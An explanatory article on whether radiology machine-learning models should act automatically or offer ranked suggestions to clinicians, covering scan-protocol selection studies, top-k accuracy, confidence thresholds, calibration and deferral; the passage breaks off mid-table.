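# Ranked suggestions or automatic decisions in radiology: when a model should leave the choice to a clinician

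## The decisions a radiology model can make or suggest

Radiology uses X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound and related methods to examine the body. Radiologists are the physicians who interpret the images. They also make many smaller decisions, such as how to run the scanner and which study to read first. Developers have built machine-learning models for most of these decisions. These are programs that learn from past cases to match an input with an answer.

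Such a model typically scores each possible answer, and the software around it determines what happens next. In automation mode, the system carries out the model's top answer without a person reviewing that case first. For example, an order for a knee MRI goes to the scanner with the scan settings the model ranked highest. In decision-support mode, the system shows one or more suggestions and a clinician decides. For the same knee MRI, a radiologist might see five possible settings and pick one. Kalra, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Automation of Radiology Protocols for Quality and Efficiency Improvement*, used these two names for two ways of running a single model. A hospital or manufacturer therefore chooses the mode, which can differ from one case to the next.

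Engineers in other fields had long faced the same choice. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far, because automation changes human work as well as replacing it. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* gives a scale specific to radiology. At level 0 the radiologist works alone, and at level 1 the radiologist validates all of the software's output. At level 3 the software acts by itself but a radiologist approves the complex cases, and at level 4 nobody validates the output. A system that decides cases when its confidence is high and refers the rest to a radiologist is near level 3.

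### From the order to the report

Suppose a patient who once had vertebrae fixed with a metal plate now has neck pain and numbness down one arm. The family doctor orders an MRI of the cervical spine (the neck) and types in the reason, called the clinical indication, but forgets to mention the plate.

When a physician orders an MRI, software can check whether it is the right test. It could suggest another examination or, in principle, change or block the order by itself. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far et al., 2026) describes AI at this stage as support for the ordering physician, with most research aimed at better documentation and closer adherence to guidelines. When a scheduler then books a scanner, a model can estimate the chance that the patient will miss the appointment. A system could send an extra reminder without anyone's approval, since a needless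 reminder does very little harm.

The next decision is the protocol, which specifies how to perform the scan, including the body region, the sequences and any contrast agent (a substance, usually injected, that makes some tissues stand out). A sequence is one programmed run of the MRI scanner, and its parameters determine how long it takes and the contrast, resolution and noise of the images. *Automated Protocoling for MRI Exams* (Denck, Haas and colleagues, 2022) describes how a radiologist chooses from the institution's own set of protocols after consulting the order, earlier scans, the medical record and relevant laboratory results. The technologist operating the scanner then has to select the same protocol on its computer.

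The private practice whose data Denck and colleagues examined had one protocol for an ordinary neck scan without contrast and another for a neck with metal in it after surgery. A model that receives only the text of our patient's order cannot determine which one applies. In automation mode, it would probably assign the ordinary protocol. In decision-support mode, it might list both, and a radiologist who opened the medical record would find the operation and choose correctly. A radiologist who did not open the record would be no better able to choose than the model. The wrong choice can make the images harder to interpret, require the patient to return for a second scan, or, at worst, lead to harm.

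During the scan, models can help to centre the patient and turn the raw signals into a picture. This reconstruction is almost inherently automatic, because nobody chooses from a list of candidate pictures. El Rai and colleagues point out that software that smooths away noise may also smooth away a faint lesion.

The finished images go to an archive, which places the study on a radiologist's worklist. Radiologists conventionally read studies in order of arrival, according to *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*. A model can suggest a different order, or the system can automatically move a study with a suspected brain haemorrhage to the top. The radiologist still makes the diagnosis in both cases. Our patient, whose scan contains nothing urgent, waits a little longer when another study moves ahead.

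At the reading stage, a model can mark a suspicious area, take a measurement or supply a ranked list of possible diagnoses. It could also decide that a study needs no human reader. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) calls this delegation and treats it as a realistic prospect for mammograms and plain X-rays but as speculative for other kinds of imaging, so somebody will almost certainly read our patient's MRI. A language model can then draft the report for the radiologist to correct and sign. A system that sent the draft directly to the family doctor would be in automation mode, and any invented finding would reach the doctor unchecked and in fluent prose.

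### Terms for describing performance

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct answer is among the model's k highest-ranked answers. If the right protocol for the neck scan stands third on the list, the case counts as a miss for top-1 accuracy and a hit for top-3 accuracy. For n cases, where yᵢ is the correct answer to case i and Tₖ(i) is the set of the k highest-ranked answers:

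top-k accuracy = (number of cases with yᵢ in Tₖ(i)) / n

The figure never falls as k grows. It measures only whether the list contains the right entry, and a clinician may still pick the wrong one.

The confidence threshold is the score above which a case goes to automation mode. The score need not be a probability. Nencka, Sherafati and colleagues (2021), in *Deep-learning based Tools for Automated Protocol Definition of Advanced Diagnostic Imaging Exams*, rescaled the model's outputs so that the lowest was zero and they added up to 1, then used the difference between the two highest as the score. Suppose the threshold is 0.40. If the top two protocols for a knee exam have outputs of 0.70 and 0.20, the difference is 0.50 and the system assigns the first protocol. If the outputs are 0.38 and 0.35, the difference is 0.03 and a radiologist gets the list.

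The automation rate is the share of cases that the model decides in automation mode. If 600 of 1,000 MRI orders score above the threshold, the rate is 60%. The rate means little without the accuracy on those 600 orders. At 95% accuracy, 30 patients would be booked for a scan with the wrong protocol, and no one would have checked the choice. Raising the threshold lowers the automation rate and should lower the share of errors among the automatic cases, provided that the score separates easy orders from hard ones.

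Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 200 chest X-rays a 90% probability of being normal, about 180 of them are normal. A score can sort cases well without being calibrated. The gap of 0.50 in the knee example is not a 50% probability, and Nencka and colleagues call their measure only a rough indicator of confidence. A department can still set a threshold on such a score by testing it on past cases, but it cannot infer the expected error rate directly from the score. Calibration also matters when a radiologist reviews suggestions. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) recommends showing radiologists calibrated confidence so that they can give more scrutiny to the doubtful cases.

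Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. For example, a radiologist may notice a faint shadow on a mammogram but dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. This is mainly a risk in decision-support mode, where safety depends on a person being willing to disagree with the software.

### Types of product

Much of the software sold for reading images falls into a few legal and commercial types. US regulations (available online in the eCFR) define four of them, and the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) matches each to its trade abbreviation ("CAD" stands for computer-aided detection or diagnosis). The four definitions don't cover a fifth type, autonomous reporting, in which the software issues a finding on an image no radiologist has read.

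| Type | What the software supplies | What the clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection aid (CADe) | A mark on a region that may be abnormal | Reads the image and judges the mark |
| Diagnosis aid (CADx) | A description of a lesion, such as a level of suspicion for cancer | Makes the diagnosis and decides on care |
| Combined aid (CADe/x) | The location and the description of a finding | Reviews the whole study |
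| Triage tool (CADt) | An alert, or a higher place on the worklist | Reads every study, flagged or not |
| Autonomous reporting | A finished finding, usually "normal" | Nothing on that case before the report goes out |

The first three types are forms of decision support, though none has to produce a list, since a single mark or score is also a suggestion.

Triage tools are harder to classify because they send alerts automatically, but the alerts contain almost no information. Under the FDA's *Product Classification*, the US regulator's catalogue of device types, the software may not pass on any information from its image analysis beyond the triage and the notification. It also may not remove any case from the reading queue, which separates it from autonomous reporting. Product names do not always reflect this distinction. Vara, a Berlin company with European certification for software that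 reports some screening mammograms as normal, sells the function as "Autonomous Triage", although it is designed so that no radiologist reads those images.

### Why the task matters

Choosing among 200 MRI protocols and calling a mammogram normal are both classification problems, but they differ in ways that affect whether a ranked list of suggestions is useful and whether the model can safely decide alone.

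Nencka and colleagues' hospital network used 200 protocols, so a list of five spares the radiologist from considering the other 195. When a mammogram reader chooses only between "normal" and "not normal", a list of two contains every possible answer, and any model has a top-2 accuracy of 100%. Support for that reader has to take another form, such as a mark or a level of suspicion. The number of answers also depends partly on how the categories are designed. Nencka and colleagues grouped the 200 local protocols into 93 standard ones and then into 48 general ones. Fewer categories make the choice easier, but someone may still have to fill in the detail that the general category leaves out.

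Some answers are also far more common than others. In Nencka and colleagues' data, the five most frequent local protocols made up about 45% of examinations, so always suggesting those five would achieve a top-5 accuracy of about 45% without a model. The imbalance is much greater in breast screening, where around 97% of mammograms are normal, according to Vara. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for that task because a program that labelled every mammogram normal would be right about 97% of the time while missing every cancer.

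The chance of catching an error before it does harm depends on who handles the case next. After the system assigns a protocol, a technologist meets the patient and may notice that the order is for the left wrist but the protocol is for the right. Later, the radiologist sees the images and can request more. These checks are limited. Nencka and colleagues note that technologists rarely change the protocol on an advanced imaging order, and the patient has already received any contrast agent by the time anyone reads the scan. For a patient who is pregnant or has acute kidney injury, contrast may improve the images and still be the wrong choice. But when software reports a mammogram as normal, no later step in the ordinary workflow brings a person back to the image. If the report is wrong, the cancer may go undetected until it causes symptoms or until the next screening round, often years later.

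The decisions also differ in how quickly they must be made. A suspected brain haemorrhage leaves only minutes to act, which is the argument for letting software raise the alarm by itself. A protocol for an outpatient MRI can usually wait until a radiologist is free, and a screening mammogram does not need an answer within the hour. In both of these cases, the pressure comes from the amount of work. Protocol requests also interrupt radiologists while they are reading other patients' scans, so even a quick choice from a list disrupts their work beyond the seconds it takes.

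Finally, a task may have more than one acceptable answer. Denck and colleagues found the same admitting diagnoses attached to different MRI protocols. Some of this variation comes from missing information, as with the metal plate, and a model given that information could resolve those cases. Some also comes from inconsistency in how people choose, which more patient data will not remove. Researchers usually score a protocol model against the protocol the department used, so a sensible alternative counts as an error. A short list suits this task because it leaves room for local preference. Reading a mammogram leaves less room for preference. Two radiologists may disagree about a shadow, but the woman either has cancer or does not, and a biopsy or later follow-up can often show who was right.

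## Assigning scan protocols: one system with two modes

Protocol assignment is the clearest example of one model used for both automation and decision support. A model can learn the task from a department's records, which contain the short text of each past order and the protocol a radiologist chose for it.

### From the order text to a score

Chillakuru, Munjal and colleagues (2021), in *Development and web deployment of an automated neuroradiology MRI protocoling tool*, give the example of an order that reads "65 yo male. r/o hematoma and abscess". "r/o" means "rule out", so the doctor wants the scan to confirm or exclude a collection of blood or pus. Their software first cleans the text by replacing the age with a general marker and mapping synonyms to one term, so that "MRI" and "magnetic resonance imaging" count as the same word. It also attaches a negation marker to every word that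 follows "no" or "rule out" in a sentence. This loses the difference between "no abscess" and "rule out abscess", although only the second is a reason to look for an abscess.

Nencka and colleagues cleaned the text less. They put everything in lower case, removed punctuation and very common words, and converted each order into a row of zeros and ones. Each place in the row stands for one word and holds a 1 if that word occurs in the order. The row had 19,212 places for words in the clinical indication and 4,615 for words in the diagnosis. This format discards the sequence of words and any word that never appeared in the training orders. A neural network, which passes the numbers through layers of weighted sums, then turned the row into one score per protocol.

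A large language model can replace the word list. In *Automated Chest CT Protocol Selection via Large Language Model Derived Text Embeddings*, Hosseini, Pouromidi and colleagues (2026) further trained Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B on chest CT requests from their own hospital. They extracted the model's internal numerical representation of each request (an embedding) instead of asking it to name a protocol. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, then used the embedding to give a probability for each of 18 protocols. Requests with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings even when they share few words.

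Each of these methods ends with a score for every protocol, and therefore a ranking that either mode can use.

### One answer or a list

Kalra and colleagues introduced the design that combines the two modes. They used more than 18,000 CT and MRI examinations from a Veterans Administration hospital, each with its order data and the protocol a radiologist had assigned. They compared a k-nearest neighbour model, which copied the protocols of the most similar past orders, a random forest, which took a vote among many decision trees, and a deep neural network. Before any cases were set aside, the models' weighted precision ranged from 0.757 to 0.824. Precision is the share of a model's assignments of a given protocol that are correct, and the weighting gives common protocols more influence on the average.

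The researchers then applied a confidence threshold and a class-frequency threshold, the second to deal with protocols with too few past examples for a model to learn from. With both thresholds, the neural network assigned 69% of protocols in automation mode, with 95% accuracy. For the remaining 31% of orders, it suggested three protocols, and the right one was among them 92% of the time.

Kalra and colleagues got these results by simulation on past orders. No scanner received an automatic protocol and no radiologist picked from a list, so the 92% is an upper limit on how often radiologists would have chosen correctly from the list.

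Nencka and colleagues tried a similar design on a much larger set of 116,224 MRI examinations from an academic hospital network in 2018 and 2019. They trained a separate network for each of the three levels of detail in the protocol names, using 70% of the orders for training and the other 34,868 for testing.

| Set of protocols | Top answer correct | Correct protocol in top five | Correct protocol in top ten |
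|---|---|---|---|
| 200 local protocols | 69.3% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| 93 standard protocols | 73.8% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| 48 general protocols | 82.8% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

For the local protocols, going from one suggestion to five adds almost 27 percentage points, but going from five to ten adds only two, partly because the correct answer was often similar to the top suggestion. Where the hospital had separate protocols for the left and right sides, the network's errors usually had the correct joint and use of contrast but the wrong side. For other protocols, they usually had the correct body part but the wrong contrast. A radiologist who sees "left wrist" and "right wrist" together can choose quickly if the order or record gives the side, but a model without that information can only guess. Nencka and colleagues propose adding a question about the side to the order form and giving the model data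 from the medical record on reasons to avoid contrast. Changing the form is probably the easiest improvement, and it would help in both modes.

Nencka and colleagues used the gap between the two highest scores, which they call "delta", to switch between modes. At a threshold of 0.10, the network for local protocols was nearly 95% accurate in automation mode, and its lists contained the right protocol more than 95% of the time.

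That is about the same accuracy as in Kalra and colleagues' simulation of automatic assignment, but far fewer orders qualified. The savings that Nencka and colleagues report, discussed below, imply that only about 27% of examinations cleared the threshold, compared with 69% at the Veterans Administration hospital. Nencka and colleagues point out that the earlier data came mainly from older men at a single hospital, while their own network served a broad urban and suburban population. They also had 200 protocols for MRI alone, while Denck and colleagues list 108 for CT and MRI combined in the earlier study. A department can't assume that another hospital's automation rate will apply to its own orders.

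A protocol chosen with high confidence can also be wrong, especially if the correct one is rare. Chillakuru and colleagues trained a model on 839 head MRI orders, only two of which were for the temporomandibular joint (the jaw joint). One test order was for a patient with persistent jaw pain and possible arthritis in that joint. The model assigned a routine brain scan with a confidence score of 0.83 out of 1. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would have booked the wrong scan without anyone seeing the order. With a threshold of 0.90, it would have made no automatic errors on the test set, which had only 151 orders.

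Their spine model chose only between scans with and without contrast. It was 83.4% accurate on 1,071 test orders, whereas always choosing "without" would have been about 63% accurate. Many of its real errors had scores between 0.60 and 0.80. These errors often involved a mechanical back problem in a patient with a history of cancer. For example, the model chose a scan without contrast for a man's sciatica, but his history of prostate cancer called for contrast.

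### How much work automation saves

Nencka and colleagues also estimated what their system would save. They multiplied the share of examinations assigned a protocol automatically by the annual volume (58,000), the time needed to choose a protocol and the hourly pay. They assumed two minutes for a technologist at $38 an hour, or one minute for a radiologist at $206 an hour. For the local protocols at a threshold of 0.10, the estimated saving was about 25% of a full-time technologist's work or 12.5% of a full-time radiologist's. For the general protocols, with a much lower threshold, they report "over 150%" for a technologist or 37% for a radiologist.

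The figure of 150% cannot follow from those inputs:

58,000 examinations × 2 minutes = 116,000 minutes ≈ 1,933 hours

A full-time year of 40-hour weeks has 2,080 hours, so choosing every protocol by hand would take about 93% of one technologist's time, and even complete automation could not save more than that. The radiologist figure of 37% of a post is plausible. At one minute each, the same examinations take 967 hours, or 46% of a post, so automating about 80% of them would save 37%. Automating 80% would save about 74% of a technologist's post, roughly half the published number, so something may have been counted twice.

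Both estimates for the local protocols imply that about 27% of examinations would be assigned a protocol automatically. That would save roughly $20,000 a year of technologist time or $54,000 of radiologist time, depending on who assigns protocols now. Nencka and colleagues call the savings modest for a network of that size.

Their calculation omits the time a radiologist saves by choosing from a short list and the benefit of fewer interruptions. It also leaves out the price of the software, its maintenance and the cost of repeating a scan after a wrong automatic choice. A single repeated MRI could cancel the savings from many one-minute decisions.

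### Newer systems and language models

A more recent system, described in *A Machine Learning System to Automate Body Computed Tomography Protocoling* (Shokrollahi, Zambrano Chavez and colleagues, 2025), always shows a radiologist the three most probable protocols and has no automation mode. It combines three models built from decision trees and uses data from the electronic medical record. For the 15 most common abdominal CT protocols, its F1 score was about 83% for a single answer and 95.5% for the top three. (F1 combines precision with recall, the share of cases needing a protocol that the model finds.) The list still scored higher than a single answer, even with data from the medical record and only 15 protocols to choose from.

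Language models changed how developers supply local knowledge. An older model needs thousands of past orders from the hospital, and someone has to retrain it when the protocols change. A language model can read the hospital's written guidelines with each request. Reiner, Chelbi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated MRI protocoling in neuroradiology in the era of large language models*, tested this at the Charité hospital in Berlin, where the neuroradiology guidelines contain 63 protocols. Their method, retrieval-augmented generation, works as follows:

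- The software splits the guidelines into short passages and turns each one into an embedding.
- It turns the doctor's clinical question into an embedding in the same way.
- It finds the four protocols closest to the question and puts them in the instructions to the language model.
- The language model picks one of the four and copies out its list of sequences.

On 100 past cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the MRI sequences with 43% accuracy when given only a list of all the sequences in use, and with 81% accuracy when given retrieved protocols. Its accuracy on whether to give contrast rose from 79% to 92%. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 improved from 38% to 70% on sequences and from 77% to 94% on contrast. The measure for sequences gives partial credit, so 81% does not mean that 81 patients would have had exactly the right scan.

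The language model cannot choose a protocol that the search has left out. In the GPT-4o runs, the right protocol was among the four retrieved for 81 of the 100 questions. The most common failure was returning narrow protocols for a vague question when the patient needed a general scan to cover several possible diseases. In two cases, the search confused the brain with the spine.

Buckley and colleagues at the University of Toronto skipped the search and put all the instructions into one long prompt. Their study appeared in *Radiology* in January 2026. Yee reports in *GPT-4o bests radiologists for protocoling abdominal and pelvic CT scans* that GPT-4o chose an optimal protocol for 96.2% of 548 patients, compared with 88.3% for the people who had made the choice in routine work. Training the model further on labelled examples did not improve on the prompt. In *A Closer Look at Automated LLM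 Protocoling for Abdominal and Pelvic CT*, Hall (2026) interviews one of the researchers, Rajesh Bhayana, who says the prompt was seven pages long and covered more than 40 protocols. A department that decides to give less oral contrast can edit the prompt the same day.

*Automating Abdominal CT Protocoling with LLMs*, an account of a 2025 study by Sacoransky and colleagues, puts the cost of processing 300 cases with two small OpenAI reasoning models at only $0.27. Most of the errors in that study were in less common and more complex protocols. Hosseini and colleagues found the same weakness in their system, although they had 285,123 chest CT requests. In a test against a panel of experts, the model was right for only 4 of 12 patients who needed a combined scan for a clot in the lung and for the surrounding tissue, while the routine choice was right for 9. For chest injuries, the model was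 right in 7 of 11 cases and the routine choice in 10. The researchers had already excluded every protocol with fewer than 100 past cases, so the test did not cover the rarest scans.

Writing a protocol is harder than selecting one. *Reliability of Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 4.1, DeepSeek V3, and Claude Opus* describes a test in which four language models wrote heart MRI protocols for 140 invented cases. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the specialist society's guidelines in 71.5% of cases. All four models are now at least a generation old, and current ones would probably do better.

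Even a stronger model cannot use facts that are missing from the order, and orders are often incomplete. Denck and colleagues cite a comparison of 315 CT and MRI orders with the doctors' own notes. The stated reason for the scan was incomplete in 81% of the orders, and the missing information could have affected the protocol in 8%. *Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model* (2026) describes one remedy, in which a language model inside the hospital's secure system reads the medical record and fills in the MRI request. The improvement came from details the ordering doctor had not mentioned, such as infection, earlier tumours and previous surgery. Such a system might have found the metal plate in our neck patient's record.

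Language models also make it harder to switch between modes. A neural network like Nencka and colleagues' scores every protocol, so a department can set a threshold. The language models in Reiner and colleagues' study returned one protocol as text, so a developer who wants to automate only the clear cases must get a confidence score another way and test whether it separates good answers from bad ones. Hosseini and colleagues' design avoids this problem because its final step produces a probability for each protocol.

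### The recorded choice as a measure of correctness

The recorded protocols usually used as the correct answers are free to collect and very numerous, but they are an imperfect measure of whether the patient got the right scan.

Hosseini and colleagues checked the recorded choices for 300 past requests against the consensus of four experienced radiologists. The protocol from routine work matched the consensus in 250 cases (83%), and the model's protocol matched it in 241 (80%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. In 21 cases the model agreed with the panel and the routine choice did not. Scoring the model against the recorded choices would have counted all 21 as errors by the model.

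Scoring the model against the records can also hide errors. In 29 of the 300 cases, both the model and the routine choice differed from the panel's choice, and whenever they made the same mistake, the model's answer would count as correct. Depending on how many of those 29 mistakes they shared, the model and the routine choice agreed in 220 to 249 cases, so the model would have scored between 73% and 83% against the records.

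The sample had at least ten past cases for each of two protocols, one for lung cancer and one for masses in the middle of the chest. The panel chose a different protocol for every one of these cases, and neither of the original two remained in the test. A model that had learned the department's habit would have scored well on those cases when judged against the records, but zero when judged against the panel's choices.

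Sometimes the recorded choice is reasonable but rests on information the model didn't have. Denck and colleagues describe a study in which IBM's Watson software decided whether muscle and bone MRI scans needed contrast. It agreed with the original decision in 83.2% of cases and with a second reader, who saw only the clinical indication, in 88.6%. Some of its apparent errors were reasonable given an incomplete order, but the patient could still have received the wrong scan.

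The same difficulty affects Chillakuru and colleagues' most striking result. Their spine model's choice differed from the recorded protocol in 31 cases where its confidence was at least 0.90. A radiologist and a neuroradiology fellow reviewed these cases and judged only two to be definite model errors, while three needed more information. By that count, the recorded protocol was the less suitable choice in the other 26. But the reviewers judged from the text of the order, and the person who originally chose the protocol may have known something from the medical record that justified contrast. The review also covered only disagreements, so it would have missed cases where the model's choice and the recorded protocol were both wrong.

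Buckley and colleagues allowed for equally good alternatives by sorting each choice into four groups. Yee gives the totals for exact matches, optimal choices and inappropriate ones, from which the rest follow by subtraction:

| Result for 548 patients | GPT-4o with the long prompt | Original human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | 497 | 417 |
| Equal alternative | 30 | 67 |
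| Reasonable but inferior | 14 | 51 |
| Inappropriate | 7 | 13 |

The humans' choices differed from the reference 24% of the time, but only 2.4% of their choices were inappropriate, and about half of the mismatches were as good as the reference. For automation mode, inappropriate choices matter most because they are the ones likely to harm a patient or require another scan. The model made fewer of them, but the numbers are so small that the difference could be due to chance (Yee gives a p-value of 0.21). The model had a much larger lead in exact matches, partly because it more closely followed the institution's guidelines, which the reference radiologists also consulted.

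An expert reference has limits too. In Reiner and colleagues' study, a single neuroradiologist with 13 years of experience set the correct answers. Two general radiologists (79% and 83%) and two first-year residents (81% and 82%) then did the same task. Their average accuracy on sequences was 81%, the same as GPT-4o's. If the test measured skill, seven years of practice should have made more difference. The test may partly measure how closely each person's preferences matched those of one neuroradiologist.

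These problems also affect the accuracy figures for automation mode. Kalra and colleagues reviewed disagreements between their model and subspecialist radiologists, and found that some of the model's choices were more appropriate and some less. So the 5% of automatic assignments that differed from the record included some acceptable scans, and some of the 95% that agreed may have been poor. Before a department sets a threshold, several radiologists should ideally review a few hundred cases, including both agreements and disagreements. They should see the full record and grade how serious each mismatch is.

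### Automatic protocols in daily use

Hospitals can automate protocol choice without machine learning. *Order Entry Protocols Are an Amenable Target for Workflow Automation*, a 2018 study, found that radiologists rarely changed the protocol on the most frequently ordered examinations. Most of the changes involved poor kidney function, an allergy to contrast, or a doctor who had ordered a general scan but wanted images of a specific organ or the blood vessels. These patterns are regular enough to be written as rules.

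Chung, Demers and colleagues studied 317,597 CT examinations at Massachusetts General Hospital from July 2020 to June 2022 in *Implementation of an Institution-Wide Rules-Based Automated CT Protocoling System* (2024). The system checked every order and assigned a protocol if its rules settled the choice. It had no confidence score, and it sent the remaining orders to a radiologist. The share of protocols assigned automatically was 27.4% in the pilot phase, 42.2% while staff were extending the rules and 64.5% in the last six months. The final share is close to the 69% in Kalra and colleagues' simulation, but this system assigned protocols for real patients.

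Orders got a protocol faster when it was assigned automatically. The average wait was 0.2 hours for automatic assignments and 2.1 hours for manual ones in the emergency department, and 0.5 and 3.5 hours for inpatients. A slow assignment can delay the scan, because the hospital's technologists send for these patients only after the order has a protocol, according to Diagnostic Imaging's account of the study. Emergency scans were completed an average of 2.6 hours after the order with automatic assignment and 4.2 hours with manual assignment. The cases themselves probably explain part of the difference, since the rules handled the orders that were easier to specify and left the complicated ones to radiologists.

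To compare quality, the researchers retrospectively reassigned protocols for 450 randomly chosen examinations. The new choices matched 212 of 214 automatic protocols (99.1%) and 233 of 236 manual ones (98.7%). With only 214 automatic cases, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 3%. Both agreement rates are far above the 83% that Hosseini and colleagues found for routine choices in chest CT, but the studies are not directly comparable because Hosseini and colleagues deliberately included many rare protocols, while the Massachusetts sample was random.

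Staff reports of problems were slightly less favourable to automatic assignment. Over the whole period, staff filed 47 quality reports about 142,286 automatic examinations (about 3.3 per 10,000) and 33 about 175,311 manual ones (about 1.9 per 10,000). There were fewer recalls of patients after automatic assignment (four) than after manual assignment (eight). All these rates are very low, and staff may have been quicker to report a new system than a colleague. But the automatic cases should have been easier, so the higher report rate deserves attention.

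Written rules have practical advantages over a learned model. A radiologist can read the rule that produced a wrong protocol and correct it, and a rule can require a kidney test result before it allows contrast. But Diagnostic Imaging notes that the rules need constant upkeep as order names and medical terms change, and that the hospital stopped using the system for children during the study. Rules work best on structured fields, and a language model is more useful when the deciding fact is in free text. A department could reasonably let rules settle the standard orders and use a model to prepare a list of possible protocols for the others.

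Nobody appears to have published a prospective trial of a protocol model, in which researchers follow new patients from the order to the completed scan and compare the results with ordinary practice. The nearest recent example is a live pilot in England, announced in Sandwell and West Birmingham NHS Trust's *Launch of an AI Agent to support the vetting of radiology referrals* (2026). The trust planned to use an AI agent on its most common ultrasound and MRI referrals from May to October 2026, with radiologists overseeing the cases. The agent would judge whether a referral was appropriate, which comes before the choice of protocol.

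Nevertheless, language models already choose protocols in practice. Bhayana told Hall that he uses one for CT in Toronto. It selects a protocol and a level of urgency in advance, and the radiologist confirms or changes them. This is decision-support mode with a single suggestion, so every order still takes some of a radiologist's time, and a wrong suggestion is used only if the radiologist accepts it.

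## Choosing which cases the model settles alone

A department that runs both modes has to set a threshold for how sure the model must be before the system acts on its answer. Researchers call this design selective prediction, because the model answers some cases and withholds its answer on others. Deferral means handing a withheld case to a person. The department can use past cases to measure how many deferrals and errors each threshold would produce before using the system on new patients.

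### The threshold curve

Suppose a department has n past orders, and the model gives its top answer for order i a score of sᵢ. For any threshold t:

automation rate A(t) = (orders with sᵢ > t) / n

automated error rate E(t) = (orders with sᵢ > t and a wrong top answer) / (orders with sᵢ > t)

The curve comes from sorting the orders from highest to lowest score, then lowering the threshold past one order at a time. Each step automates one more order and adds a point, with the automation rate on the horizontal axis and the error rate on the vertical axis. The table shows some of the points for ten invented orders, where the model's fourth, eighth and tenth most confident answers are wrong.

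| Orders automated | Automation rate | Errors | Automated error rate | Error rate with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The curve always ends at the model's overall error rate, because at that point the system automates everything. Before that, it can rise and fall. One confident mistake pushes the rate up to 25%, and the next three correct answers bring it down again. With thousands of orders, most of the jumps disappear, but the left end stays rough because it contains few cases. A cautious department will probably want to operate near that end.

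The last column shows the best possible curve for a model with the same overall accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real models fall short of it. They call the automation rate "coverage" and plot accuracy instead of error. Nencka and colleagues' network was right for 69.3% of local protocols, so if its score had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the system could have automated 69.3% of orders without error. With the actual score, only about 27% of orders qualified for automation, and slightly more than 5% of those were wrong.

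No score could close that gap completely, because some orders leave out facts needed to choose the protocol. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the rest of such a gap to models too simple for the task, scores that rank wrong answers above right ones, samples that are too small, and faults in training or changes in the data.

The same threshold can also produce different error and automation rates in two models. At high thresholds, Nencka and colleagues' network for local protocols was more accurate than their network for general ones, but it automated far fewer orders. To compare two models fairly, a department should measure their error rates at the same automation rate.

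### What moves the curve

Poor calibration does not necessarily move the curve. Suppose a model is overconfident, and answers it gives a 95% probability are right only 90% of the time. Lowering all the scores without changing their ranking keeps the same orders at the front of the queue, so the curve stays the same. Only the threshold for each point on the curve changes.

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) found this in practice in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. They trained five neural networks on 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid lumps. Their system recommends a needle biopsy, suggests that none is needed, or sends the image to a radiologist. Recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.029 to 0.014, but the average error rate over the whole curve was 0.045 with recalibration and 0.044 without it, a difference small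 enough to be due to chance.

The choice of score made more difference. Sadib and colleagues sorted the images by how much the five networks disagreed, but sorting by the networks' average top probability would have reduced the average error rate from 0.045 to 0.031. However, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study of breast screening in which the probability of cancer was not always a good guide to certainty. When the researchers added a measure of uncertainty for the most suspicious region of the image, the system could decide 38% of examinations alone, with almost no change in the number of women recalled or cancers found.

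#### Rare conditions

Miscalibration moves the curve when it is worse for some answers than for others. If 5% of patients have a condition, a model can output "absent" with high confidence nearly every time and usually be right. A patient who has the condition may then get a confident "absent", and the model settles the case alone. When the model does detect the condition, its probability may be only 50%, so the case goes to a clinician even though the model's answer is correct.

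In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found that withholding predictions on uncertain cases can lower a model's performance. They tested models that used chest X-rays and medical records to identify 25 conditions in intensive care patients. They measured performance by the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Their best basic model had an average AUROC of 0.739 on all patients. When it withheld uncertain cases, its AUROC averaged 0.705 over the possible uncertainty thresholds, although withholding those cases should have raised it.

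Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the model's raw scores by one number, left this figure at 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised it to 0.764, although the overall calibration error more than doubled. The overall error mostly reflects the common answers, so it is a poor check on whether deferral will work for rare ones.

Separate thresholds help when the same score carries a different risk of error for different answers. For example, a score of 0.90 might mean 98% accuracy when the model chooses a spine scan without contrast and 85% when it chooses one with contrast. A single threshold would send too many of the first group to radiologists or automate too many of the second. Separate thresholds also make sense when one kind of mistake, such as calling a cancer normal, does more harm than another.

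These thresholds have to depend on the model's answer, because nobody knows the correct answer yet. In Chillakuru and colleagues' test, the model confidently chose a routine brain scan for a patient with jaw pain, so a strict threshold for jaw scans would not have helped. A written rule that sends every order mentioning the jaw to a radiologist would have caught the mistake.

Each threshold also needs enough past cases. If the model got 20 out of 20 right, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Even with 5,000 images, Sadib and colleagues' threshold for recommending a biopsy ranged from 0.55 to 0.92 depending on which images they used to set it, and the share of images sent to radiologists ranged from 23% to 39%.

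#### A new hospital

A model's ranking can fail on patients or scanners unlike those in its training data. Sadib and colleagues applied their system with the same thresholds to 614 images from a different collection.

| Result | Original collection | New collection |
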